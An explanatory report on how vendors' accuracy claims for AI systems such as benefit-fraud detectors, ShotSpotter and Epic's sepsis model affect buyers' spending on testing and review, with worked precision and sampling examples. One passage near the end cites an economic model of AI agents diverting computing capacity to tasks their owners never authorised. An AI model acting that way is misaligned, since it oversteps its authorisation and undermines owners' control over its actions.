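# How Vendors' Reliability Claims Affect What Buyers Spend on Overseeing AI Systems

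## Reliability claims and the oversight a buyer pays for

A state agency that pays unemployment benefits wants software that flags claims likely to be fraudulent. A company offers a system that it says is 98 percent accurate. Before the agency signs, it has to decide how many caseworkers will review the flags, because a wrong flag can stop the payments of someone who did nothing wrong. If the agency trusts the figure, it may think a small team is enough, but that team will miss mistakes a larger one would have caught if the system is less accurate than claimed on this agency's cases.

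The agency is hypothetical, but decisions like this one are common. *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* (Blake) reports that Nevada has spent about $1 million, and West Virginia nearly $900,000, on a system that helps caseworkers find payment errors in food-assistance cases. Many public bodies could not build such a system themselves. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 employees of seven American cities for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* and found that five of the cities had no capacity to develop AI in house. A buyer must decide how much to spend on making sure the system works, and often has to rely mainly on the seller's own statements. Do sellers who overstate reliability cause buyers to spend less on checking? If so, which rules on disclosure, warranties and enforcement counteract the effect?

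Here, the vendor is the company that sells or licenses an AI system, and the buyer is the organisation that acquires and uses it. A reliability claim is any statement by a vendor about how often its system is right, fails or is biased, whether in an advertisement, a bid, a technical document or a contract. Some reliability claims contain no percentage. For example, when the data company SAS announced its sale to Nevada, it predicted that its model would become "even more precise" at telling administrative errors from fraud as it took in more monthly data. A claim is overstated if it implies better performance than the system delivers in the buyer's use, even if the vendor makes it in good faith, for instance by quoting a true result from a test on another organisation's cases.

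Oversight investment is the money, staff time and expertise that a buyer spends on testing an AI system, reviewing its outputs, monitoring it and correcting its errors. Before signing, a buyer can ask for the vendor's test results, run the system on its own past cases or start with a small pilot. Chile's national digital agency, for example, created an internal "sandbox", a closed environment in which it tests vendors' claims before full deployment, according to the Open Contracting Partnership's *Governments risk “expensive failures” without smarter AI procurement, new report warns*. In the contract, the buyer can insist on an acceptance test, which the system must pass on the buyer's own cases before the buyer accepts or pays for it. The buyer can also ask for warranties, a right to audit the system and a plan for handling failures. Once the system is running, oversight consists of staff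 review of flagged cases, spot checks on unflagged ones, error statistics and a working appeals process. In Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026), Amanda Renteria, who heads Code for America, suggests also watching for a sharp drop in the number of people found eligible. All of this takes money and staff time even when it finds no problems, which makes it easy to cut.

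### What an accuracy figure counts

Several measures of error differ mainly in which cases form the denominator. The results for the unemployment agency are as follows.

| Measure | Out of | The share that |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | all claims | the system sorts correctly, whether honest or fraudulent |
| False positive rate | honest claims | the system wrongly flags |
| False negative rate | fraudulent claims | the system misses |
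| Base rate | all claims | truly are fraudulent |
| Precision | flagged claims | truly are fraudulent |

The vendor quoted accuracy, but the agency's staffing decision depends much more on precision and the number of flags, because caseworkers will have to review the flagged claims. Precision is the share of those claims that are actually fraudulent. Where fraud is rare, a system can be right about 98 percent of all claims and still be wrong about most of those it flags. Blake reports that a state review of 22,000 fraud determinations from MiDAS, Michigan's earlier unemployment-fraud system, found no fraud in 93 percent of them, which puts precision for that batch at 7 percent.

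False negatives are among the claims that nobody flagged, so a buyer that spends its whole oversight budget on reviewing flags will never find them.

### Why buyers depend on the vendor's word

A buyer often cannot see how good a system is before paying for it. The cities that Johnson and colleagues studied had to negotiate and sign contracts before they could use systems that vendors kept behind a paywall. Vendors often did not volunteer basic information, and some refused to provide it, saying it was proprietary. In one chatbot purchase, an employee said the risk of inaccurate answers was "not part of the conversation" with the vendor. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes governments relying largely on information from vendors when deciding whether to adopt AI. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Life Gives You AI* that vendors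 have good reason to publish flattering results and withhold the others. They compare AI to a "market for lemons", the economists' term for a market in which buyers cannot tell good products from bad ones and so choose badly.

Buyers can largely check a vendor's reliability claims about a transcription tool by using it, because users see the garbled sentences. Using a fraud detector may not reveal its errors. In an agency's records, an honest claimant who loses benefits and never appeals looks the same as a fraudster the system caught, and a fraudster the system missed looks the same as an honest claimant. These errors stay undiscovered unless someone investigates independently, which agencies do not always do. The California State Auditor (2021) found that the state's unemployment agency did not measure the effectiveness of any of its tools for preventing or detecting fraud, so it did not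 know whether it was using ineffective techniques that delayed payments to legitimate claimants.

Economists classify goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. A buyer can inspect a search good, such as clothing, before paying, but learns the quality of an experience good, such as wine, only after buying it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added the credence good, whose quality the buyer may be unable to judge even after purchase. The standard example is car repair, which opens the survey of the field in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006). The motorist can tell that the car runs again, but not whether it needed the new part. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) lists the provision of software among its examples, alongside repairs and medical treatment.

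They also separate two definitions that the literature tends to conflate. Under the first, which they adopt, buyers do not know what they need but can observe how well off the purchase leaves them. Under the second, buyers know what they want but find it expensive to judge, even after purchase, whether they got it, as with organic food. A fraud detector fits the second definition better, because the agency knows it wants correct flags but lacks a cheap way to find out whether the flags are correct.

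Checking a system's reliability is expensive, but a buyer with enough money can do it. An agency that pays investigators to work through a random sample of cases, both flagged and unflagged, will learn roughly how often its system errs. Spending on oversight therefore makes the system less like a credence good and more like an experience good. If an overstated claim persuades the buyer to spend less on oversight, it also becomes less likely that anyone will discover the overstatement.

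*Advised by an Algorithm* (Biermann, Horton and Walter, 2025) reports an experiment that gives some idea of which kind of information helps. In it, 1,565 people online estimated the number of dots in a series of images, with advice from an algorithm. In the main part of the experiment, the algorithm sampled only the edges of each image, where the dots were sparser, so its estimates were consistently too low. Participants who saw an explanation of the method, including which areas the algorithm sampled, followed the advice less but estimated no better. Those who saw the correct number after each round also followed the advice less, but they estimated more accurately. An earlier version of the paper, *Algorithmic advice as a credence good*, concluded that people in this setting could not verify the algorithm's quality. Estimating dots for small bonuses is very different from running a benefits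 agency, but an agency is in a worse position than the participants who saw the correct numbers, because it has to pay to find out each correct answer.

Dulleck and colleagues used a laboratory market with 936 participants to test several possible protections for buyers of credence goods. Theory predicted that the market would be efficient if sellers had to supply a quality sufficient for the buyer's need (liability) or if buyers could see which quality the seller supplied (verifiability). In the experiment, liability had a large effect and verifiability had at best a minor one. Competition between sellers lowered prices but did not make the market more efficient when there was no liability. The goods came in only two qualities, so the result does not apply directly to software, but it gives a reason to doubt that more information is enough to protect buyers without some consequence for the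 seller.

### From the claim to the errors

An overstated reliability claim causes harm by reducing oversight only if it makes the buyer trust the system more, the buyer therefore spends less on oversight, and the lower spending lets more errors through. Any of these steps can fail. A procurement officer may discount everything a salesperson says, a statute may fix the number of reviewers, or the reviewers may have been catching no errors in the first place.

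The easiest part to test is whether claims change beliefs. A researcher can describe the same system to comparable buyers, vary only the stated accuracy, and ask how many errors they expect. Erlei and colleagues came close to this in an experiment where participants could hand decisions to any of ten systems, some of them poor. Those who saw each system's accuracy score avoided the poor ones at high rates, though they read the scores less well as the share of poor systems rose. Stated accuracy clearly affected their choices, but the scores were true, if incomplete, and participants were choosing for themselves in a short online task. A buyer has more reason to distrust a vendor trying to win a contract, and may have more colleagues to raise doubts.

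Showing that beliefs change spending requires budget data, such as the number of reviewers an agency planned, the hours it set aside for testing and the audits it paid for. A buyer who expects fewer errors gains less from each additional reviewer, so spending should normally fall as confidence rises. The best evidence would compare buyers with the same system and similar caseloads who had heard different figures from the vendor. If an agency fixed its review team before it heard the vendor's figure, the figure cannot explain the size of the team. Causation may even run the other way, because an agency that has already decided to save money may welcome a high accuracy figure that makes the saving look safe.

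Testing whether spending on review reduces errors requires cases whose right answers have been established independently of the system and its reviewers. One can then compare how many errors reach the public under heavier and lighter review. Payroll records are not a substitute, because paid reviewers do not always check. *Bias in the Loop* (Ugale, 2026) describes over-reliance on an AI system's risk score as a predictable feature of how fraud examiners work under pressure. Where review had already become a formality, cutting it may do little further harm. An overstated claim could also let errors through without any change in the budget if reviewers who have heard "98 percent" spend less effort on each case, and a study of spending alone would miss this effect.

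### Other reasons for weak oversight

An investigator may find that the vendor's bid inflated the system's accuracy and that almost nobody is checking its output. The inflated figure may not have caused the lack of checking. There are usually at least three other explanations, and they often apply to the same purchase.

A buyer may lack the expertise to oversee a system, whatever the vendor says about it. Arkansas used an algorithm to set hours of home care under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Kevin De Liban, who successfully sued the state over the algorithm, told Axios that for more than a year and a half it had "nobody on staff" who could explain how the algorithm worked mechanically. In one of the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied, staff asked vendors for performance figures but could not tell whether the answers were good, so even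 an honest figure would not have helped them much. A lack of expertise can limit oversight on its own, and it may also give an overstated claim more influence, because a buyer who cannot test a system has little else to rely on.

Or the buyer may have bought the system to need fewer staff. Axios describes states turning to AI to reduce caseloads as stricter eligibility rules for benefits bring more work. Nevada was under financial pressure because, under a 2025 federal law, states whose payment error rate in food assistance exceeds 6 percent will have to cover part of the cost of benefits. SAS puts the penalty that Nevada risked at $52 million, roughly fifty times what the state spent on the system. SAS also describes state food-assistance systems as underfunded and "supported by a shrinking workforce". Nevada's caseworkers still review the cases that the system ranks as risky. But when the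 business case for a system depends on saving staff time, the buyer already plans for little review and may cite the accuracy figure only to justify it.

Finally, an error may mostly harm someone other than the buyer. When a family wrongly loses food assistance, the family bears most of the harm and the agency bears little. Official statistics can reinforce this imbalance. The main payment error rate covers overpayments and underpayments, but a finance commentator quoted by Blake notes that it leaves out wrongful denials of eligible people, which a separate measure covers. A state could improve its rate and escape the penalty while wrongly denying more people. Michigan has reported how many food-assistance cases its own AI tool reviewed and the dollar value of the potential errors it found, but has not disclosed how often the tool flags a case wrongly.

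Oversight may be weak because the vendor inflated its accuracy figure or because the buyer doesn't bear the cost of some errors. The kinds of errors a buyer checks for can help distinguish these explanations. If the inflated figure weakens oversight, the buyer would relax its checks on every kind of error the figure covers. A buyer that escapes the cost of some errors would still look hard for overpayments, which cost it money, but neglect wrongful denials, which do not. The remedy also depends on the cause. Forcing a vendor to correct its figure helps a buyer that would have acted on the right one. An agency that cannot interpret the figure needs people who can, and an agency that doesn't bear the cost of its mistakes may change nothing until a rule requires it to test the system or compensate those it harms.

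## Checking what a claimed accuracy figure means

A buyer who wants to know how reliable a system will be first has to find out what the vendor counted. The claim "98 percent accurate" can't be judged true or false without those details, and two systems for which it is true can need very different numbers of reviewers.

The buyer first needs to know which measure the figure reports, and then which cases the vendor used: how many there were, where and when they arose, and what share actually had the feature the system is meant to detect. Vendors sometimes test on material unlike the buyer's. This weakness was central to the US government's case over Workado's claim that its detector of AI-written text was 98 percent accurate.

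An accuracy figure depends on who decided the right answer for each test case and what they had already seen. Benefit records are a risky source of right answers, because a new system that repeats an earlier system's undiscovered mistake will be marked correct. The figure also depends on what counts as an error. Investigators cannot settle every case, and a vendor that leaves out the unsettled ones, or treats them as correct, will report a better figure than one that counts them as errors.

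An average can hide a group for which the system works badly. Suppose a system processes 100,000 claims, 5,000 of them filed in Spanish, and makes 5,000 errors in total. It could be wrong about 30 percent of the Spanish claims and less than 4 percent of the others, and the vendor could still truthfully advertise 95 percent accuracy. The figure also applies only to one version of the software at one date, and accuracy can change as vendors retrain their models, buyers change the settings, and fraudsters change their methods.

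With all of this filled in, the vendor's claim might read, "In March 2026, version 4.2 flagged 600 of 15,000 claims drawn at random from one state's filings, and investigators who had not seen the flags judged 390 of the 600 to be fraudulent." A buyer could repeat that test and plan its review team knowing that 35 percent of the flags were wrong. The buyer still would not know how much fraud the system missed, because nobody investigated the other 14,400 claims.

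### Base rates and wrong flags

Suppose the unemployment agency receives 100,000 claims, and 2 percent of them are fraudulent. The system correctly classifies 95 percent of the fraudulent claims and 95 percent of the honest ones.

| | Fraudulent | Honest | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,900 | 4,900 | 6,800 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 93,100 | 93,200 |
| All | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

The system has the same error rate on honest and fraudulent claims, but there are 49 times as many honest claims, so most of the people it flags are honest. Of the 6,800 claims it flags, 1,900 are fraudulent, which is a precision of 28 percent. A program that flagged nobody would catch no fraud but would still be 98 percent accurate, because it would be right about every honest claim.

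An agency that took "95 percent accurate" to mean that 95 percent of the flags are right would expect 340 of the 6,800 flags to be wrong. In fact, 4,900 would be wrong, about fourteen times as many. A manager who expects 340 might reasonably decide that a quick look at each flag is enough. A buyer who misunderstands what a true accuracy figure measures can therefore spend too little on review.

The general formula for precision is:

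precision = (base rate × share of fraud caught) ÷ (base rate × share of fraud caught + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

If 10 percent of claims were fraudulent, the same system would have a precision of 68 percent. At a base rate of 0.5 percent, precision would be 9 percent. A vendor that tested the system on equal numbers of fraudulent and honest claims could truthfully report a precision of 95 percent, but the agency's precision would be far lower. Since agencies rarely know their true fraud rate, a sensible buyer calculates precision for both a low and a high estimate of that rate.

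The formula also shows which improvements would raise precision most. If the system caught every fraudulent claim instead of 95 percent of them, precision would rise only from 28 to 29 percent. To reach 90 percent precision, the vendor would have to cut the false positive rate from 5 percent to about 0.2 percent.

Los Angeles County ran into this problem with Project AURA, a pilot in which its child protection department and SAS, the company that later supplied Nevada, scored children by their risk of a tragic outcome. The pilot ended in October 2014. Nash (2017) told the county's board in *Examination of Using Structured Decision Making and Predictive Analytics* that the tool correctly identified 171 children at the highest risk but also gave high scores to 3,829 who were not at risk, a precision of about 4 percent. These results came from past reports of abuse or neglect, and according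 to WitnessLA, the county never used AURA on an actual case.

*Supervisors Are Right to Push L.A. County on Replacing SDM*, a column in The Chronicle of Social Change, called the trial a "spectacular success". It reported that among families with an earlier referral, the top 10 percent of scores would have picked out 171 critical incidents, or 76 percent of the deaths and severe injuries. If both accounts describe the same set of flags, as the matching 171 suggests, the trial covered about 40,000 referrals and about 225 critical incidents, a base rate of around 0.6 percent. On those figures, a flagged child was seven to eight times as likely as the average child in the trial to come to serious harm.

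The columnist reported the share of serious cases that the system caught, while Nash reported how many of its warnings were wrong. Both figures can be correct, and which to use depends on what the county would do with a flag. If a supervisor only reread the file, 4,000 readings might be worthwhile to reach 171 children in danger. Starting an intrusive investigation after each flag would be much harder to justify. Nash feared that so many false positives would overwhelm the department, and he also objected that SAS's closed model did not show how it calculated scores. The county dropped the system.

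AURA's results are little evidence about what the county uses today, because it began piloting a different model in August 2021. Los Angeles County DCFS's *DCFS Shares Risk Stratification Pilot Insights, Data Online* (2022) states that this model was developed with university-based researchers. Los Angeles County DCFS's *Report Addendum No.1* (2026) states that the model is meant to support closer supervision of high-risk investigations, but warns against relying too heavily on any one method.

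### How an error gets into the figure

ShotSpotter, a gunshot detector that SoundThinking sells to police departments, shows how much an accuracy figure can depend on who reports the errors. Sensors around a city pick up loud bangs. Software filters out sounds that are clearly not gunfire and locates the source of the rest. Company employees then listen to the recordings and decide, ideally within a minute of the sound, whether to alert the police. SoundThinking advertises the system as 97 percent accurate.

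The company paid for the audit behind that figure. Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023) explains how errors are counted. A police department must first report a possible mistake. ShotSpotter then opens a ticket, reviews the incident and decides whether it was a false alarm, a missed shooting, a wrong location or no error at all. If the police find nothing at the scene and don't report it, the alert counts as correct. On this basis, Edgeworth confirmed an accuracy of 97.63 percent for 2022, when the company sent out 270,367 alerts, and found that clients had reported that there was no gunfire in 0.36 percent of cases.

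SoundThinking reports a false positive rate of 0.5 percent. That term usually means the share of harmless bangs that the system mistook for gunfire. But Edgeworth's list of the data it requested includes the alerts and the reported errors, not a count of the bangs that the company dismissed, so the figure is probably the share of alerts that were false. That would imply a very flattering precision of 99.5 percent.

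Edgeworth Analytics saw that police departments differ in how diligently they report errors, and tested whether this affected the accuracy figure. It removed the departments that reported least, and separately recalculated the figure as if those departments had reported as often as the one at the 10th percentile, with every additional report a genuine error. Neither change lowered accuracy by as much as 1 percent. In the earlier edition, *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (2022), the lowest figure in the table of such checks is 96.65 percent. But the checks only compare departments with one another. If nearly all departments fail to report alerts where officers found nothing, raising the lowest reporting rates to the 10th percentile does little to correct the problem.

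Many such alerts may well go unreported. Matthews, Murray and Dean (2022) point to Chicago, where police found no evidence of a gun crime after 45,620 of 50,176 alerts in 2020 and the first half of 2021. The company's figures leave out any of those 45,620 alerts that police did not report to it.

New York's police department used yet another measure. When it renewed its contract in 2021, it added a performance target of 90 percent, which it calculated as follows:

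alerts ÷ (alerts + shootings the system missed + shootings the system or its reviewers wrongly dismissed)

False alarms raise this score because each one adds to the number of alerts. In Manhattan in February 2022, the company sent 105 alerts, missed 25 shootings and wrongly dismissed 5, for a score of 78 percent. With another 165 false alerts that month, it would have scored 270 out of 300, or 90 percent, and met the target. The company could therefore have raised its score by sending more false alerts, whether or not it ever tried to.

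The New York City Comptroller's June 2024 *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight* used a different measure, the share of alerts that police could confirm as shootings, for instance through shell casings, video, a victim or a witness. That share was between 8 and 20 percent in the eight months the auditors sampled from 2022 and 2023. In June 2023, officers confirmed 122 of 940 alerts as shootings, judged 47 to be unfounded and could not determine whether the other 771 were shootings. The auditors estimated that officers spent 427 hours that month on the alerts they did not confirm.

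SoundThinking (2024) replied that the audit "measures the wrong thing", since officers may find no evidence of a real shooting. A revolver leaves no casings, a gunman may pick them up or fire from a car, and witnesses may refuse to talk. The company also supplied recordings from cases where the police had not confirmed a shooting, and said even an untrained listener could hear gunfire in them. The police department added that detectives may later confirm a shooting that officers could not confirm at the scene, but the department does not track how often this happens.

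These objections are sound, so 13 percent is the lowest plausible precision for June 2023 rather than the best estimate. If all 771 unsettled alerts were real gunfire, precision would have been 95 percent. The true figure lies somewhere in that wide range, and the police department, which had paid the company $45.4 million by then, had no data that could narrow it. Even in the best case, the 5 percent of alerts that officers judged unfounded is well above the advertised 0.5 percent. However, June may not be typical because of fireworks, and the company's figure is an average over all its customers.

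The agreed formula seems to have shaped what the department looked at. The department received monthly performance scores but did not calculate the share of alerts that led to confirmed shootings, though it had the records to do so. The formula may not be the only reason, because the department also believed that confirmed shootings were a poor measure. It also did not track the hours officers spent on false alarms, so the auditors had to reconstruct them by matching two databases by hand. Speed was a better argument for the system, but the department had not compared response times for alerts with those for emergency calls about outdoor gunfire either. The auditors made that comparison for June 2023 and found that officers reached the scene 1 minute 38 seconds sooner for alerts, while public data had suggested a gap of about 5 minutes.

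The audit did not end the contract. In February 2025, Comptroller Brad Lander returned the renewal on procedural grounds and complained, in New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* (2025), that the company had no incentive to reduce false positives. SoundThinking replied that all its New York contracts include performance standards and financial penalties. Both statements are consistent with the contract the auditors described, whose penalties apply to missed shootings. Two weeks later, SoundThinking (2025) announced a renewal worth about $21.8 million. On its web page about whether anyone has tested for false alerts, *Has ShotSpotter or any of its customers ever tested the system*, SoundThinking cites the 0.5 percent figure, which depends on clients' complaints.

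The definition of an error matters just as much when a system writes text. LexisNexis, a publisher of legal databases, promised that the linked citations in its AI research tool would be free of hallucinations, the usual term for things an AI system makes up. In 2024, Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tested this tool and two from its rival Thomson Reuters, and they published the results in *Hallucination-Free?* (2025). They asked each tool 202 legal questions and counted an answer as a hallucination if it misstated the law or the facts, or cited a source that did not support it. By that definition, the tools hallucinated on 17 to 33 percent of the questions.

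A link can lead to a real case that does not support the sentence citing it, so a narrow promise about citations could be true while many of the answers were wrong. A law firm that heard "hallucination-free" and stopped checking answers would have misread the promise in the vendor's favor. The Stanford study's questions were also harder than a firm's daily work, and some included a false premise to test whether the tool would notice, so the error rates do not apply directly to that work. The error rates are also old. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI published scores of 74 to 78 percent for four AI tools on a set of legal research questions, compared with 69 percent for lawyers. None of the tools from the Stanford study was among the four, so the result shows that the field has advanced but not whether those products improved.

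### An acceptance test, step by step

A buyer can best settle such questions with an acceptance test. The buyer first fixes the version and settings it means to use, then draws cases at random from its own recent work. The vendor should not choose the cases or see the answers beforehand, since it could then tune the system to them.

The case for local testing is especially clear in hospitals. Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, sells a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic's documents reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUC is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Wong and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019 and found an AUC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented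 Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, 2021). At the alert threshold they examined, the model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, 12 percent of which involved sepsis, and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis.

Next, the buyer needs correct answers from a source other than the system. For benefit claims, two investigators could examine each sampled case without seeing whether the system flagged it, and a third could settle their disagreements. They should record "cannot tell" as a separate answer. The buyer can then define how such cases count toward the pass mark, which would have prevented much of the argument in New York.

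An accuracy figure can also mislead if it counts late warnings, since a correct warning can be useless once the doctor has ordered the test. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran and colleagues found that Epic's model performed close to chance when they counted only the scores from before clinicians had started to act on a suspicion of sepsis. STAT, a health news outlet, reported in 2022 that Epic had overhauled the model and now recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients' data before using it. The Michigan results therefore describe an old version, and a hospital that buys the current one needs to run its own test.

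The buyer then runs the system silently on live cases, while caseworkers decide each case as usual without seeing the output. This protects claimants from an untested system and keeps the flags from influencing the decisions that the buyer will compare them with. A silent run also shows how many flags arrive in a week, which the agency needs to know before it can plan a review team. The run should last long enough to cover the buyer's difficult periods, such as a wave of layoffs for an unemployment agency or the weeks of fireworks for a city testing a gunshot detector.

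The buyer then breaks the results down by the groups that matter, such as claimants who file in another language or patients in intensive care. For a fraud detector, the false positive rate is especially important because it measures how often the detector flags honest people in each group. Precision can differ between groups simply because their base rates differ.

The buyer should write down the pass mark before anyone sees a result. It might require that at least 60 percent of flags are correct, that the system catches at least 80 percent of known fraud, that flags stay below 150 a week and that no group's false positive rate exceeds a stated limit. By the end of a trial, staff have worked on the system for months and the vendor usually has an explanation for any shortfall, so the buyer can easily start to see 52 percent correct flags as good enough.

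### How many cases to check

Finding no errors in a few cases is weak evidence that a system is accurate. If a system is wrong 5 percent of the time, the chance that it gets *n* random cases right in a row is 0.95 to the power *n*, which first drops below 5 percent at 59 cases. So a buyer who checks 59 random cases and finds no errors can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 5 percent. A buyer who finds one error needs a larger sample to support the same conclusion.

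| To support an error rate below | Cases needed with no errors | Cases needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 59 | 93 |
| 2 percent | 149 | 236 |
| 1 percent | 299 | 473 |

Dividing 3 by the error rate gives approximately the figure in the middle column. The buyer has to choose the sample size in advance, because someone who keeps adding cases until the results look right will eventually pass a bad system. A good system can also fail a test on a small sample. One that errs only 1 percent of the time has about a 45 percent chance of making at least one mistake in 59 cases.

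These numbers apply only to the kind of case the buyer sampled, and it's easy to sample the wrong kind. A random 59 of the agency's claims would include about one fraudulent claim, and the program that flags nobody would make no errors on such a sample about 30 percent of the time. To show that the system misses less than 5 percent of fraud, the agency needs to test it on 59 fraudulent claims and have it catch them all. Finding that many by random sampling would require investigating about 2,950 claims.

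Wrong flags take much less work to measure. If investigators check 400 randomly chosen flags and find that 28 percent are correct, the true precision probably lies between about 24 and 32 percent, which is close enough to plan a review team. To estimate missed fraud, the agency could run the system on fraud cases it has already proved, which takes hardly any investigation. But those are cases its existing methods can find, so the system may do worse on the rest. A modest random sample of unflagged claims helps guard against a large failure, though in the example above a sample of 1,000 would contain only about one fraudulent claim.

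The requirement applies to each group separately. An agency that wants to support a claimed error rate below 5 percent in each of six language groups needs at least 59 cases from each group, and small groups may not produce that many in a year. The agency must then either run the trial for longer or accept that it doesn't know whether a small group's error rate is that low, and review more of that group's cases by hand.

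### What buyers have found by testing

Testing early can improve the product. In San José, California, the city's privacy office checked a gunshot detector from Flock Safety, a competitor of SoundThinking, during a pilot. Northeastern University's *The Mystery of AI Gunshot Detection Accuracy Is Finally Unraveling* reports that the city confirmed 50 percent of the first 123 alerts as gunfire and found 34 percent to be false alarms. Flock recalibrated its sensors in July 2023. After that, the city confirmed 81 percent of alerts and found 7 percent to be false, with 12 percent undetermined. Some of the improvement might reflect a change in the noises around the sensors, but Flock would have had much less reason to recalibrate without the city's figures. San José also reported the undetermined alerts separately, which avoided New York's dispute over how to count them.

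A buyer that waits may find that nobody kept the records it needs. Researchers who independently evaluated ShotSpotter in Fayetteville, North Carolina, could not compare the accuracy of its alerts with that of emergency calls because they had no comparable outcomes for shootings reported only by phone (Wilson Center for Science and Justice, *Wilson Center Releases Independent Evaluation of Fayetteville’s ShotSpotter Installation*).

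The Dutch municipality of Nissewaard was already using an algorithm from the company Totta Data Lab to pick out welfare recipients for fraud checks when it asked TNO, a Dutch research institute, to review the system. TNO judged it not reliable enough in 2021, and the municipality stopped using it. By then the system had helped decide which residents were investigated, which a silent trial would have prevented.

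Chicago is now trying to test a new gunshot detection system before it buys one. It stopped using ShotSpotter in 2024 and has received bids from nine firms, including SoundThinking. Cherone (2026), in *Chicago to Test New Gunshot Detection System*, reported in October that the city would start a pilot in six police districts within two weeks, partly to "independently evaluate vendors' claims" before making a long-term investment. CBS News' *City making changes to Chicago's gunshot detection pilot program* reports that the plan has been changing. The city had not said which system it would test, and has yet to publish any results. If it only sends officers to look for casings, it will be left with a large number of unresolved alerts, as New York was. Police could also fire blanks and set off fireworks at times and places unknown to the vendor, which would show how many shots the system misses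 and how often fireworks cause a false alarm.

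## Deciding how much oversight to pay for

Once a buyer has an estimate of a system's error rate, from the vendor or from its own test, it must decide how many of the system's decisions people should check. The usual economic answer is to compare the cost of one more check with the loss it is expected to prevent.

Suppose an agency's system makes 100,000 decisions a year and gets a share *p* of them wrong. Each error that nobody corrects costs *L* dollars. A reviewer catches and fixes a share *d* of the errors, and each review costs *c* dollars. A review prevents a loss only if the system was wrong and the reviewer notices, so it pays for itself when:

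p × d × L > c

Dividing both sides by d × L gives the error rate above which review saves more than it costs, c ÷ (d × L). If a review costs $20, reviewers catch 80 percent of errors and an uncaught error costs $500, that threshold is 20 ÷ (0.8 × 500), or 5 percent. The agency should review every case if the error rate is above the threshold, and none if the rate is below it and all the cases look alike.

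The agency doesn't know *p*, so it acts on the rate it believes. If the vendor claims an error rate of 2 percent and the agency believes it, a $20 review appears to save only $8, so the agency reviews nothing and expects to lose $1 million a year to errors. If the true rate is 10 percent, it loses $5 million. Full review would have cost $2 million and let through 2,000 errors costing another $1 million, for a total of $3 million. The overstated claim has therefore cost the agency $2 million, even though it applied the rule correctly.

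An average error rate can be a poor guide to which cases to review, because cases are rarely all alike. The fraud detector in the earlier example was wrong about 5 percent of all claims, which is exactly the threshold here. But it was wrong about 72 percent of the claims it flagged and about 0.1 percent of the rest. If every error cost $500, reviewing a flagged claim would save $288 on average, and reviewing an unflagged one would save about 43 cents.

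### What an audit is worth

The agency could discover the overstatement cheaply by reviewing 400 randomly chosen cases at $20 each, for a total of $8,000. If the vendor's claimed error rate of 2 percent were right, reviewers who catch 80 percent of errors would find about 6. If the true rate were 10 percent, they would find about 32, far too many to attribute to chance.

Such an audit is worth buying even for an agency that mostly believes the vendor. Suppose the agency thinks the error rate is either the vendor's 2 percent or 10 percent. Learning that it is 10 percent would save about $2 million, so an $8,000 audit pays for itself if the agency sees more than a 0.4 percent chance of the higher rate. Going straight to full review makes sense only if that chance is above 37.5 percent, because the expected error rate is then above 5 percent.

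So an overstated claim can easily lead a careful buyer to forgo full review, but it would have to remove nearly all doubt to lead the same buyer to forgo an audit. When an agency has not even sampled its system's decisions, the vendor's claim is unlikely to be the whole explanation. It may also be expensive to determine the right decision in each case. If investigators had to spend $500 per case to do that, the audit would cost $200,000, and the agency would pay for it only if it thought there was at least a 10 percent chance that the system was bad.

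### Losses that fall on others

The agency in the example bears the full $500 cost of each error. If it bore only $100 and the people it serves bore the other $400, its threshold for review would rise to 20 ÷ (0.8 × 100), or 25 percent, and it would review nothing even if the vendor truthfully reported an error rate of 10 percent. This would minimize the agency's own costs, which would be $1 million a year without review and $2.2 million with full review. Without review, the people it serves would lose another $4 million a year, though they had no say in the decision.

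| Buyer's loss per error | Review pays above | Reviews if told 2 percent | Reviews if told 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 25 percent | no | no |
| $500 | 5 percent | no | yes |
| $2,000 | 1.25 percent | yes | yes |

An overstated reliability claim changes the number of reviews only if the buyer's threshold is between the claimed error rate and the true one. With these costs, that applies to buyers who lose between $250 and $1,250 per error. Whatever the vendor claims, buyers with larger losses review everything and buyers with smaller losses review nothing.

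The same split between private and public losses is central to Catalini, Hui and Wu's *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026). They argue that AI is lowering the cost of automating work faster than people can lower the cost of verifying it. Deploying unverified systems then becomes rational, even when nobody is deceived, for a firm that keeps the gains while others carry much of the risk.

Buyers do not necessarily spend too little on verification. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, November 2026) models firms whose AI agents may divert computing capacity to tasks the owners never authorised. Owners can pay for verification, such as hidden tests, that makes diversion less attractive. When every firm verifies more, useful production expands and wages rise, so each owner gains less than expected. If diversion posed no wider danger, a small coordinated cut in verification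 would raise welfare. If diversion also raises the risk of an economy-wide loss, the same cut could raise or lower welfare. But moving a little money from AI capacity to verification does raise welfare in the model. The model concerns misbehaving agents and economy-wide wages, so it has little bearing on a benefits agency that has believed a sales pitch, but it is still a reason not to assume that more checking is always better.

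### When the system really is better

Spending on review should fall as a system's true reliability rises. In the running example, a review saves $40 on average at a 10 percent error rate, $8 at 2 percent and $2 at half a percent. An agency that stops reviewing a system with a true error rate of 2 percent has made a sensible decision, so an investigator who finds no reviewers there doesn't yet have evidence that the vendor overstated the system's reliability.

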